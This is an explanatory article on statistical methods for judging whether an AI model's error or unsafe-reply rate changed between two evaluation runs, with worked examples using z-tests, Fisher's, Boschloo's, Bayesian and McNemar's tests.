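# Testing whether an AI model's error rate has changed between two evaluation runs

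## What does it mean to say that an error rate has changed?

In an evaluation of an AI model, the model answers a set of prompts, a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) marks each reply, and the score is the share of bad replies. Developers update their models often, and they or an outside evaluator may run the evaluation again after an update. The second score rarely matches the first. Testing for a change in the error rate means working out whether the gap between the two scores reflects a real difference, or whether running the evaluation twice on the same model could easily have produced it.

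In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 400 prompts, once each, and the grader marks 12 replies as unsafe. The developer then updates the model, and the evaluator repeats the evaluation and counts 22 unsafe replies in 400. The observed share of unsafe replies has nearly doubled, from 3.0% to 5.5%.

A *trial* is one prompt given to the model once, with the reply graded as an error (in this example, an unsafe reply) or not. A *run* is one complete pass of the evaluation, here 400 trials. The *error rate* is the share of trials that the grader marks as errors.

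### Could an unchanged model do this?

The count could go from 12 to 22 even if the update had no effect. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe reply on the next. If the evaluator also drew new prompts for the second run, that batch may have contained more difficult ones. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, also lists hardware and the evaluation procedure as things that affect a score.

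Each run has an *underlying rate*, the rate that endless trials under the same conditions would give. A run can only estimate this rate, and the estimate will be off by some amount. The two runs together produced 34 unsafe replies in 800, or 4.25%. If that were the underlying rate both times, each run of 400 should contain about 17 unsafe replies, give or take roughly 4. The actual counts, 12 and 22, are each 5 away from 17. Neither count would be unusual alone, though it is less common for one run to fall that far below 17 and the other that far above. A difference between runs that share the same underlying rate is called *sampling noise*.

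The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance deviation in an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that sets out the basic statistics for language-model evaluations, gives the formula for scores that can only be 0 or 1:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed error rate and n is the number of trials. The product p(1 − p) measures how much single trials vary, and dividing by n accounts for how deviations cancel when averaged over many trials. For the first run, p(1 − p) is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Dividing by 400 gives 0.00007275, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points. The second run has a standard error of 1.14 points. Because the formula takes the square root of n, halving the standard error requires four times as many trials.

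The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 400 prompts are really 100 requests in four wordings each, they carry less information than 400 separate requests would. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. When Miller recomputed the standard error for DROP to account for this grouping, it was about three times as large as the one calculated by assuming independence.

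A 95% *confidence interval* usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which gives 1.3% to 4.7% for the first run and 3.3% to 7.7% for the second. The first interval is rough because that run had only 12 errors. If evaluators built many intervals this way, and the assumptions held each time, about 95% of them would contain the underlying rate. The 95% is therefore a property of the method, not the probability that a particular interval contains the rate.

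Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies tend to draw error bars of one standard error on each side, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers take them for near certainty. In the running example, the 95% intervals he recommends overlap for the two runs. With one-standard-error bars, the first stops at 3.9% and the second starts at 4.4%, so the chart seems to show a clean separation. Checking whether 95% intervals overlap isn't a reliable test either, since they can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so it is safer to test the difference itself.

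### The p-value and the two ways to be wrong

Such a test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that both runs have the same underlying error rate. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. The simplest test for two independent runs gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the example. This means that if the underlying rate had not changed, about 8% of such pairs of runs would show a gap at least this wide, in either direction.

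The p-value of 0.08 is calculated by assuming that chance alone was at work, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption. It therefore does not mean there is an 8% chance that the rise was a fluke. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this reading, with the same number, among 25 common misinterpretations. The p-value also contains no information about what the update was. Suppose one update retrained the model's refusals from scratch and another corrected a spelling mistake in a menu. Both could yield 12 and then 22, with the same p-value, but there would be far more reason to suspect a real change in the first case.

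By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. This rule can produce a *false alarm*, which declares a change when the underlying rate is the same, or a *missed change*, which fails to detect a real one. With a cut-off of 0.05, and if the test's other assumptions hold, false alarms should occur in no more than about 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. Missed changes have no such limit, and their frequency depends on the size of the real change and the number of trials. The probability of detecting a change of a given size is the test's *power*. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, warns that an evaluation with few questions will probably miss small differences. For a fixed number of trials, a stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but increases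 missed changes.

So the example's p-value of 0.08 is not significant, but that is far from showing that the model is as safe as before. An underlying rise of 2.5 points fits the data better than no rise, and missing an increase in unsafe replies may do much more harm than spending a few days on a false alarm. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association advised against basing any scientific, business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Confidence intervals help somewhat, because they show the range of changes that are compatible with the data. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read these statistics, found that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain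 an interval is.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The error rate has changed" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The narrowest claim is that the updated model gives unsafe replies to the 400 prompts in this evaluation more often than the old one did. This claim goes beyond the difference between the two observed counts. It means that the updated model would still give more unsafe replies on average if the evaluator put the same prompts to both versions many times, so that random variation in the replies averaged out.

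A wider claim is that the error rate has changed across all prompts of this kind, including those nobody has written. People usually care about this claim because the model's users will type their own prompts rather than the evaluator's 400.

The third claim is that the update caused the difference. A p-value alone cannot establish this. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, and that a very small one "does *not* tell us which assumption is incorrect". If the evaluator switched to a stricter grader between the runs, the p-value could be tiny even though the model behaved exactly as before. Changed settings and other causes unrelated to the model could also produce a tiny p-value.

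To support the causal claim, the two runs have to be alike in everything except the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that comparisons across versions or points in time should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. It allows more flexibility in prompt format and model settings, because an evaluator who wants to know the best a model can do may need to tailor the prompt to it. That flexibility makes sense for tests of capability, which are the guide's main subject. It is less useful for testing whether an update raised the rate of unsafe replies, since a tailored prompt could also explain the rise.

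### Fixed prompts or a sample of prompts

The first two claims need different standard errors. For the narrow claim, the 400 prompts are fixed and only the replies vary, while for the wider claim the prompts are also a sample, and another 400 might have been easier or harder. Miller takes the second view and treats the questions as drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". He splits the variance of a score into a part due to which questions were drawn and a part due to the model's varying answers to a given question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise.

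In the example, how much the choice matters depends on how the risk of an unsafe reply is spread across the prompts. If 12 of the 400 prompts always drew an unsafe reply and the other 388 never did, repeating the same prompts would give 12 every time, so there would be no noise on the fixed view. The error rate would still vary across fresh samples of prompts, with the standard error of 0.85 points worked out above. If every prompt instead carried the same 3% risk, the standard error would be 0.85 points on either view, because it wouldn't matter which prompts were sampled. Real evaluations probably fall somewhere between. For example, if 24 prompts each had an even chance of drawing an unsafe reply and the rest had none, the standard error would be 0.61 points for these 400 prompts and 0.85 for the population.

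With one trial per prompt, the textbook formula suits the wider claim but tends to overstate the uncertainty of the narrow one. To estimate the narrow claim's uncertainty more accurately, the evaluator has to collect several replies to each prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same point. It calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". In its comparison of 22 models, some pairs may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

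Wang gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and neither ever varies its answers. B is certainly better on those 100 questions. But the result is very weak evidence about other questions, because the random selection of questions alone gives each count a standard deviation of about 5. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since the same questions would give 50 and 52 every time, and that agreement could be mistaken for precision.

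The right view depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Wang accepts the fixed view for a case like a driving test with published questions, where the goal is to know those questions. The same reasoning applies to a list of known attacks that a developer has promised to block. For most evaluations, he thinks the questions stand in for a broader ability, so the data noise has to be included in the uncertainty. Psychologists face the same choice with the items on their tests. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) cites reanalyses of randomized trials in which treating the items as a sample added enough uncertainty to change the conclusions.

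The population view has its own weakness, because people rarely draw test prompts at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for even part of their questions. Test makers more often picked questions to cover a topic or took what was available. A confidence interval accounts for chance in an imagined random draw, but not for bias in the choice of prompts. In a before-and-after comparison, some of that bias may cancel because both runs share it, but an update can improve a model on the kinds of prompt the test includes and make it worse on the kinds it leaves out.

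### How often evaluators report a test

The widely repeated figure that only 16% of AI benchmark papers use statistical tests also comes from Bean and colleagues. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* page states it that way, and Arawjo repeats it. But in their results section, Bean and colleagues report that 16.0% of the papers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results, which would seem to include papers that showed error bars but ran no test. The share that ran a significance test is therefore at most 16%, about 71 papers, and may well be lower.

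The figure is also limited to papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. All the papers introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, so the count is at best an indirect guide to how developers compare one version of a model with the next. A newer count is more favorable but covers only 27 papers. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early work on one class of model, found that 12 of the 27 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results, so 15 gave at least one.

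Omitting error bars can mislead readers. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Published error bars can also mislead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing the same year found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. Readers can use the formula above to calculate a standard error from a published percentage and the number of prompts, but if Messing is right, it would be wise to treat the result as a minimum.

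## Which test suits two independent runs?

Suppose the evaluator in the running example drew 400 prompts for the first run and a fresh 400 from the same source for the second. The prompts aren't paired across runs, so the two error counts are independent, meaning that a lucky first run doesn't change the chance of a lucky second one. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for language-model evaluations, also applies methods for independent runs when only the two overall scores are available and the replies can't be matched by prompt. If both runs used the same prompts and the individual grades are available, a paired test such as McNemar's is usually better.

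Several tests suit two independent runs. With 12 errors in one run of 400 and 22 in another, they give p-values between 0.08 and 0.11, so the choice of test hardly matters. It matters much more when errors are very rare, as they often are in safety testing.

### The two-proportion z-test

The z-test divides the difference between two error rates by the standard error of that difference. Each observed rate has a variance (the square of its standard error) of p(1 − p)/n. When two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Under the null hypothesis p is the same for both runs, so the test estimates it from all 800 trials together, which gives the 4.25% worked out earlier:

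pooled standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = √(0.0425 × 0.9575 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.01426

z = (0.055 − 0.030)/0.01426 = 1.75

By the central limit theorem, the chance deviation in an average closely follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, when there are enough trials. About 8% of the area under that curve lies at least 1.75 standard errors from the centre, counting both sides, so the example's p-value is 0.08.

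Software often presents the same calculation as Pearson's chi-squared test, whose statistic is z squared. Some programs apply a continuity correction by default, which raises the p-value here to 0.11, so two people can get different p-values from the same counts without either making a mistake.

An evaluator who only cares about a rise could count upward deviations alone. This halves the p-value to 0.04, which makes the example significant at the 5% level. The test is fair if the evaluator committed to it before seeing the results. Someone who chooses the direction after seeing which way the error rate moved will raise false alarms about 10% of the time while claiming 5%.

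To estimate the size of the rise, the evaluator drops the assumption that the rates are equal and uses each run's own rate in the standard error:

√(0.03 × 0.97/400 + 0.055 × 0.945/400) = 0.01424

The 95% interval for the 2.5-point increase extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from −0.3 to +5.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with a slight improvement or with a rise that would take a 3% error rate above 8%.

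### Fisher's exact test

The z-test relies on the bell curve, which fits poorly when there are only a few errors. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting possibilities. It starts from a table of the results:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Second run | 22 | 378 | 400 |
| Total | 34 | 766 | 800 |

Imagine writing each of the 800 grades on a card, shuffling the cards and dealing them into two piles of 400. If the update changed nothing, the real split of the 34 unsafe replies should look like the result of such a deal. The probability that exactly 12 of the 34 land in the first pile is

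C(400, 12) × C(400, 22)/C(800, 34) = 0.031

where C(400, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 cards from 400. Adding the probabilities of 11, 10, 9 and so on down to zero gives 0.057 for a first pile with 12 or fewer. A split at least as uneven in the other direction is equally likely, because the piles are the same size. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.11.

When the runs differ in size, the probabilities of the possible splits of errors between them are no longer symmetric, and a two-sided p-value has two common definitions. One doubles the smaller tail. The other, which is more common in software, adds up the probabilities of all splits no more probable than the observed one. The second can give a p-value below 0.05 even when the matching 95% interval for the odds ratio (the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other) includes 1, which means no change. *Practical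 Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) gives an example with 7 events in 262 trials against 30 in 494, where the p-value is 0.04996 and the interval runs from 0.177 to 1.014. With two runs of equal size, both definitions give the same p-value and this problem does not arise.

Fisher's test is *conservative*, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than its cut-off allows, because errors come in whole numbers. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and there are 34 errors in total. A split of 11 and 23 has a p-value of 0.052, which just misses the cut-off, and the next possible split, 10 and 24, has a p-value of 0.021. The effective cut-off for this total is therefore 0.021. The z-test errs slightly the other way. It gives 11 and 23 a p-value of 0.035, so it raises an alarm there too, and its false-alarm rate for this total is 5.2%.

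The *mid-p* value is a simple way to reduce the conservatism. It counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 12 and 22 errors it is 0.083, close to the z-test's 0.080. Using it no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, although the rate tends to stay near that figure.

### How Barnard's and Boschloo's tests gain power

The deal of cards always contains exactly 34 unsafe replies, but if the two runs were repeated, the total could be 27 or 41. Barnard's test allows for this variation. For each error rate the two runs might share, it adds up the probabilities of all pairs of error counts that differ at least as much as the observed pair. The p-value is the largest of these sums, so the guarantee holds whatever the shared rate is. There are several ways to rank which pairs "differ more", so the name covers a family of tests.

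Boschloo's test is a member of this family that ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-values. Suppose one run of four trials has no errors and another has four. There are 70 ways to place four errors among eight trials, and 2 of them put all the errors in one run, so Fisher's p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. If the total number of errors can vary and both runs have an underlying error rate of p, the probability that one run has no errors and the other has four is 2p⁴(1 − p)⁴. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 2/256. No other result has such a small Fisher p-value, so Boschloo's p-value is 2/256, or 0.008.

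Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's. For any given total number of errors across the two runs, the chance of a Fisher p-value as small as the observed one is at most that p-value, and averaging over totals cannot raise that chance. Boschloo's test therefore detects every change that Fisher's test detects, and some that Fisher's test misses, with the same limit on false alarms.

These tests take more computing, and their p-values can change in odd ways when data are added. Fay and Hunsberger describe one version that gives a p-value of 0.0496 for 5 successes in 9 against 7 in 7. Adding one trial to the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if the trial succeeds and to 0.172 if it fails. It is hard to see why another success in a group with no failures should weaken the evidence that the group is better. Such jumps shrink as the counts grow.

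### Should the total be fixed?

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a test should treat the total number of errors as fixed. They call doing so "fixing the margins" or "conditioning on the margins" because the totals appear in the margins of the table.

The case against Fisher's test is that it treats the total of 34 unsafe replies as fixed in advance, when the evaluator fixed only the number of trials, at 400 per run. A test's false alarm rate should describe what would happen if people repeated the evaluation as they actually carried it out. Fixing the total also loses information, by up to 26% according to *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*. *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* compared the power of several tests and found Fisher's the weakest, with Barnard's next and the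 chi-squared test above both. However, the chi-squared test can gain power by raising more false alarms than it should, so its higher power is a weaker reason to choose it than it seems.

The argument for fixing the total is that you can learn almost nothing from 34 errors in 800 trials about how the errors divide between the runs. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, compare the total to the size of a medical trial. Researchers may have had a good chance of getting no funding and so no patients, but once they have 100 patients in each group, they analyse the data as a trial of that size, because the trials they might have run are irrelevant. Choi and colleagues also find that fixing the total often loses almost no information, which is compatible with a worst-case loss of 26%. They attribute most of the trouble to the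 jumps between possible p-values.

Frank Yates, a statistician who defended Fisher's approach, thought the argument about power depended too much on fixed cut-offs. He argued that much of the apparent advantage of the other tests would disappear if researchers reported the p-value instead of whether it fell below a cut-off. Fay and Hunsberger note that most of the discussants of Yates's paper agreed with him about fixing the total, including Barnard, who had first proposed not fixing it.

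When errors are rare, the z-test can overstate the evidence for a change. Suppose an evaluator runs 400 trials before an update and 400 after, and sees no errors in the first run and four in the second. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.045, just below a cut-off of 0.05. Fisher's test gives 0.12, because if the underlying rates are equal, each error is about as likely to fall in one run as the other, and the chance that all four fall in the same run is about 1 in 8. Fisher's test seems needlessly strict if judged by its overall false alarm rate. With an underlying error rate of 0.5% in both runs, it raises a false alarm in about 0.5% of comparisons, while the z-test does so in about 4%. But the z-test stays below 5% largely because 43% of these comparisons produce three errors or fewer, too few for it to raise an alarm at all. The 4% figure therefore understates the risk of a false alarm for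 an evaluator who has already seen four errors.

The better test probably depends on how it will be used. A developer who applies the same alarm rule to hundreds of updates cares about the false-alarm rate across all of them, which favours Boschloo's test. The case for fixing the total number of errors, as Fisher's test does, is stronger for someone comparing a single pair of runs. Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test when speed matters, an unconditional test (one that doesn't fix the total) when power matters more, and the mid-p value when a strict guarantee is not essential.

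Choi and colleagues prefer *likelihood ratios* to p-values. For 1 success in 10 against 5 in 10, they list p-values from 0.049 to 0.143, depending on the method. A likelihood ratio measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In the running example, separate rates of 3.0% and 5.5% make the observed counts about 4.7 times as probable as a shared rate of 4.25% does. This is modest evidence of a change, especially since two rates chosen to fit the data always fit at least as well as one.

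### Intervals for the size of the change

The interval of −0.3 to +5.3 points came from a formula that fails for error rates near 0% or 100%. If neither run has any errors, the formula gives standard errors of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that 400 trials are enough to prove the two true error rates are identical.

Newcombe's interval avoids this. It begins with a *Wilson interval* for each run, which contains every rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate:

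|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here depends on the candidate rate p instead of the observed one, so it does not collapse when the evaluator sees no errors. Solving for p gives 1.7% to 5.2% for the first run and 3.7% to 8.2% for the second. If l₁ and u₁ are the lower and upper limits for the first run, and l₂ and u₂ those for the second, Newcombe's limits for the change are:

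lower = (p₂ − p₁) − √((p₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p₁)²)

upper = (p₂ − p₁) + √((u₂ − p₂)² + (p₁ − l₁)²)

The lower limit combines how far the second rate could be below its observed value with how far the first could be above its own. The upper limit does the reverse. In the example, the interval is −0.3 to +5.5 points, almost the same as the simple formula gives. For two runs of 400 with no errors, it is −0.95 to +0.95 points, which is far more believable than the simple formula's 0 to 0. Bowyer and colleagues consider the method harder to implement than the simple formula, but it fits in a few spreadsheet cells.

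Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the error rates is significant. Intervals built with the simple formula stop overlapping only when the gap between the rates exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors. The difference is significant once the gap exceeds about 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This second threshold is always smaller, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. When the standard errors are equal, a test that requires separate intervals needs a gap 41% larger than necessary, which is equivalent to using a significance cut-off of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

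If the second run had produced 26 unsafe replies instead of 22, the intervals would be 1.3% to 4.7% and 4.1% to 8.9%, which overlap. But the z-test would give a p-value of 0.020 and Fisher's test 0.029, so the rise would be significant under both. With 12 unsafe replies in the first run, the intervals overlap until the second run has 29.

### A Bayesian comparison

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the underlying rate rose. The price is a *prior*, a description of which underlying rates seemed plausible before anyone saw the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After x errors in n trials, the updated description of the rate is a beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1:

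Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

For the running example, this gives Beta(13, 389) for the first run and Beta(23, 379) for the second. The evaluator draws a few thousand random values from each distribution, pairs them up and subtracts the first run's value from the second's. The share of pairs in which the second rate is higher estimates the probability that the rate rose, here about 96%. The middle 95% of the differences, from about −0.3 to +5.4 points, form a *credible interval*. Unlike a confidence interval, it contains the true change with 95% probability, provided the prior is sensible.

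Under independent uniform priors, a model that failed 3% of the time before an update is as likely to fail 60% of the time afterward as 3%. Most updates probably leave the rate much closer to where it was. The uniform priors also give zero probability to the rate staying exactly the same. An evaluator who expects small changes, or often none, should be less than 96% sure that the rate rose.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that a more informative prior could give tighter intervals, but warn that people rarely know the right one and that a bad choice introduces bias. When they generated data that did not match the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide in small evaluations, though this problem faded fairly quickly as the number of trials grew. They also cite a 1969 result that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which favour perfect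 performance for one model and complete failure for the other. This correspondence also helps explain why Fisher's test requires so much evidence.

### When the first run has no failures

Many safety tests target behaviour so rare that it may not appear in a run. The underlying rate may still be above zero after 400 trials with no failures. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, called the *rule of three*, is an approximate upper 95% confidence limit for the underlying rate when n trials produce no failures. For 400 trials, the limit is about 0.75%, or 1 failure in 133.

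It is tempting to use that limit as a tripwire. Four failures in the second run would be a rate of 1%, which is above 0.75%, so the rate must have risen. But the second run's rate is uncertain too, and the tripwire ignores this. Fisher's test accounts for both runs. If the underlying rates are equal and the runs are the same size, each failure is like a coin toss that decides which run it lands in. The probability that all k failures land in the second run is about (1/2)ᵏ, and counting the opposite result as well doubles it:

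two-sided p-value ≈ 2 × (1/2)ᵏ

If the first run has no failures and the second run is equally large, Fisher's two-sided p-value is about 0.06 (1/16) with five failures in the second run and about 0.03 (1/32) with six. The evaluator therefore needs six failures to get below 0.05. That number is nearly the same for runs of 400 and runs of 40,000, because the trials without failures hardly affect the p-value. Larger runs help by making it easier to reach six failures, and how large they need to be depends on the size of the change the evaluator wants to detect. An evaluator who decided in advance to test only for a rise needs five failures.

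The methods disagree most in this range:

| Unsafe replies in two runs of 400 | z-test p-value | Fisher p-value | Mid-p value | Probability of a rise (uniform priors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 22 | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 96% |
| 0 and 4 | 0.045 | 0.124 | 0.062 | 97% |
| 0 and 5 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 98% |
| 0 and 6 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 99% |

With 0 failures in the first run and 4 in the second, an evaluator who chooses the test after seeing the counts could report the rise as either significant or non-significant, so it is best to name the test beforehand. The failures themselves deserve attention whatever the p-value. For example, if the four replies contain working instructions for a weapon, the developer should investigate them whether or not the rate has changed.

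### How small is too small for the normal approximation?

Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation on simulated evaluations, where they knew the underlying rate and could check how often an interval contained it. In each experiment they drew 100 underlying rates and simulated 200 evaluations per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They repeated all of this five times with different random numbers.

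For a single model, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even in small evaluations. In simulated comparisons of two independent models, the normal interval for the difference again contained the true value far less than 95% of the time in small evaluations, while the Bayesian interval performed well. Intervals derived from Fisher's test were too wide, especially in small runs.

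Accurate intervals were harder to get when questions came in groups, such as several about one passage of text. In small evaluations, the normal interval still had the wrong coverage after its standard error was corrected for the groups. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every evaluation size.

The 92.5% figure probably understates the problem for safety tests. In that experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew the underlying rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most of the simulated models failed often enough for the bell curve to fit reasonably well. With an underlying rate of 3% and 100 trials, a direct calculation shows that the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, because nearly 1 run in 5 has at most one error and the interval then ends below 3%. With 400 trials at the same rate, the interval contains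 the true rate almost 95% of the time.

The number of errors is therefore a better guide to whether the z-test is suitable than the number of trials. A common rule of thumb is to use the z-test when each run is expected to contain at least five errors and at least five error-free replies. The running example passes easily, with about 17 errors expected in each run. A run of 2,000 prompts with an underlying error rate of 0.1% fails, because only two errors are expected.

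Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and they deliberately avoid naming a size at which it becomes safe. They argue for using the other methods anyway because they do no worse in large evaluations and much better in small ones. The calculations are also fast, with the slowest in their experiments taking a fifth of a second.

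## What changes when both runs use the same prompts?

Evaluators often use the same prompts in both runs. In the running example, the model would answer the same 400 prompts before and after the update, so each prompt would have two grades. The two error counts would then not be independent. If the old model gets a prompt wrong, the new one probably will too, and a batch with many difficult prompts raises both error rates.

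The z-test for independent runs adds the variances of the two rates. When the runs share prompts, the variance of the difference has a third term:

Var(difference) = Var(first rate) + Var(second rate) − 2 × Cov(first rate, second rate)

The covariance measures how strongly the two error rates rise and fall together. Two versions of a model usually fail on similar prompts, so the covariance is positive and the formula for independent runs gives a standard error that is too large. An evaluator who uses that formula will miss changes they could have detected with the same data.

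### McNemar's test

A prompt can fail in both runs, pass in both, fail only in the first or fail only in the second. A prompt that fails in both adds one error to each run, and one that passes in both adds none, so neither affects the difference between the runs. The whole difference comes from the *flips*, the prompts whose grade changed.

The two underlying rates are:

rate before = P(fails both times) + P(fails only before)

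rate after = P(fails both times) + P(fails only after)

These are equal exactly when P(fails only before) = P(fails only after). So under the null hypothesis a flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how surprising the split of the flips would be if a coin had decided it. With f flips, of which k went in the less common direction, the exact two-sided p-value is:

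p = 2 × [C(f, 0) + C(f, 1) + … + C(f, k)]/2ᶠ

If the flips divide evenly, the formula can exceed 1, and the p-value is then 1.

Suppose 8 prompts failed both times, 4 failed only before the update and 14 failed only after it. The totals are still 12 and 22, and 18 prompts changed result. If the direction of each change were decided by a fair coin toss, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 equally likely outcomes, and in 4,048 of them four or fewer prompts would have failed only before the update. The two-sided p-value is 2 × 4,048/262,144 = 0.031, so the rise is significant at the 5% level.

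If instead only 2 prompts failed both times, 10 failed only before and 20 failed only after, the totals would be the same but the p-value would be 0.099. A net rise of 10 is weaker evidence of a change among 30 flips than among 18, because 30 flips produce a difference that large more often by chance.

| Failed both times | Failed only before | Failed only after | Exact two-sided p-value | Standard error of the change |
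|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.78 points |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.031 | 1.05 points |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.099 | 1.36 points |
| 0 | 12 | 22 | 0.121 | 1.45 points |

So with 12 failures before and 22 after, the p-value can be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.12. Someone who kept only the totals can't calculate it, so evaluators should save the grade for every prompt.

The standard errors in the table come from the share of prompts that flipped and the observed change:

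standard error = √((share of flips − change²)/n)

The 95% interval for the rise is 0.4 to 4.6 points with the split of 4 and 14, and −0.2 to 5.2 points with the split of 10 and 20. The independent formula gives a standard error of 1.42 points in every row, which would be about right if failures before and after were unrelated. In that case, we would expect fewer than one prompt (400 × 0.03 × 0.055 = 0.66) to fail both times.

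A small difference in totals can also hide flips that go mostly in one direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared kinds of pushback that might make a model abandon its answer. For one model, two kinds succeeded at rates less than a percentage point apart. But among the questions where only one of the two succeeded, one kind succeeded about three times as often as the other.

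McNemar's original version approximates the coin tosses with a bell curve. It gives a p-value of 0.018 for the split of 4 and 14, compared with the exact 0.031. In a close case, the choice of version can determine whether the p-value falls below 0.05. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, for which the approximate p-value is 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. In the paper's simulations of 500 questions, with models that were right 50% to 90% of the time, both versions kept false alarms within about a point of 5%, but the exact test detected slightly fewer real changes. When failures are as rare as in the running example, there are far fewer flips, and the exact test is the safer choice. The *evalci* library uses it automatically when there are fewer than 25 flips.

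### Detecting a drop of less than one point

Developers often make a model cheaper to run by *quantization*, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, uses McNemar's test to check whether such changes have damaged a model. If accuracy hasn't changed, about half of all flips should be from right to wrong. The paper uses an exact version of the test and makes it one-sided, so that only an excess of flips from right to wrong counts as evidence of damage.

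They also calculate how much ignoring the pairing inflates the standard error. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly and 10% of its answers flip between right and wrong from one run to the next. The formula for independent runs gives each question a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Under the null hypothesis, the true variance of the difference is the share of flips, 0.1. The formula therefore overstates the variance by a factor of five and the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

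The loss is smaller when errors are rare. In the running example, the independent formula overstates the standard error by 35% for the split of 4 and 14 and by only 4% for the split of 10 and 20.

One comparison used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without quantization of its attention calculation and its *KV cache*, where a model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed. On 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.79 points from 42.4% after quantization. About 9% of the answers flipped, roughly 1,240 from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. Pooling all the questions gave a one-sided p-value of 0.000017. The formula for independent runs would have given a standard error of 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and a two-sided p-value of about 0.07.

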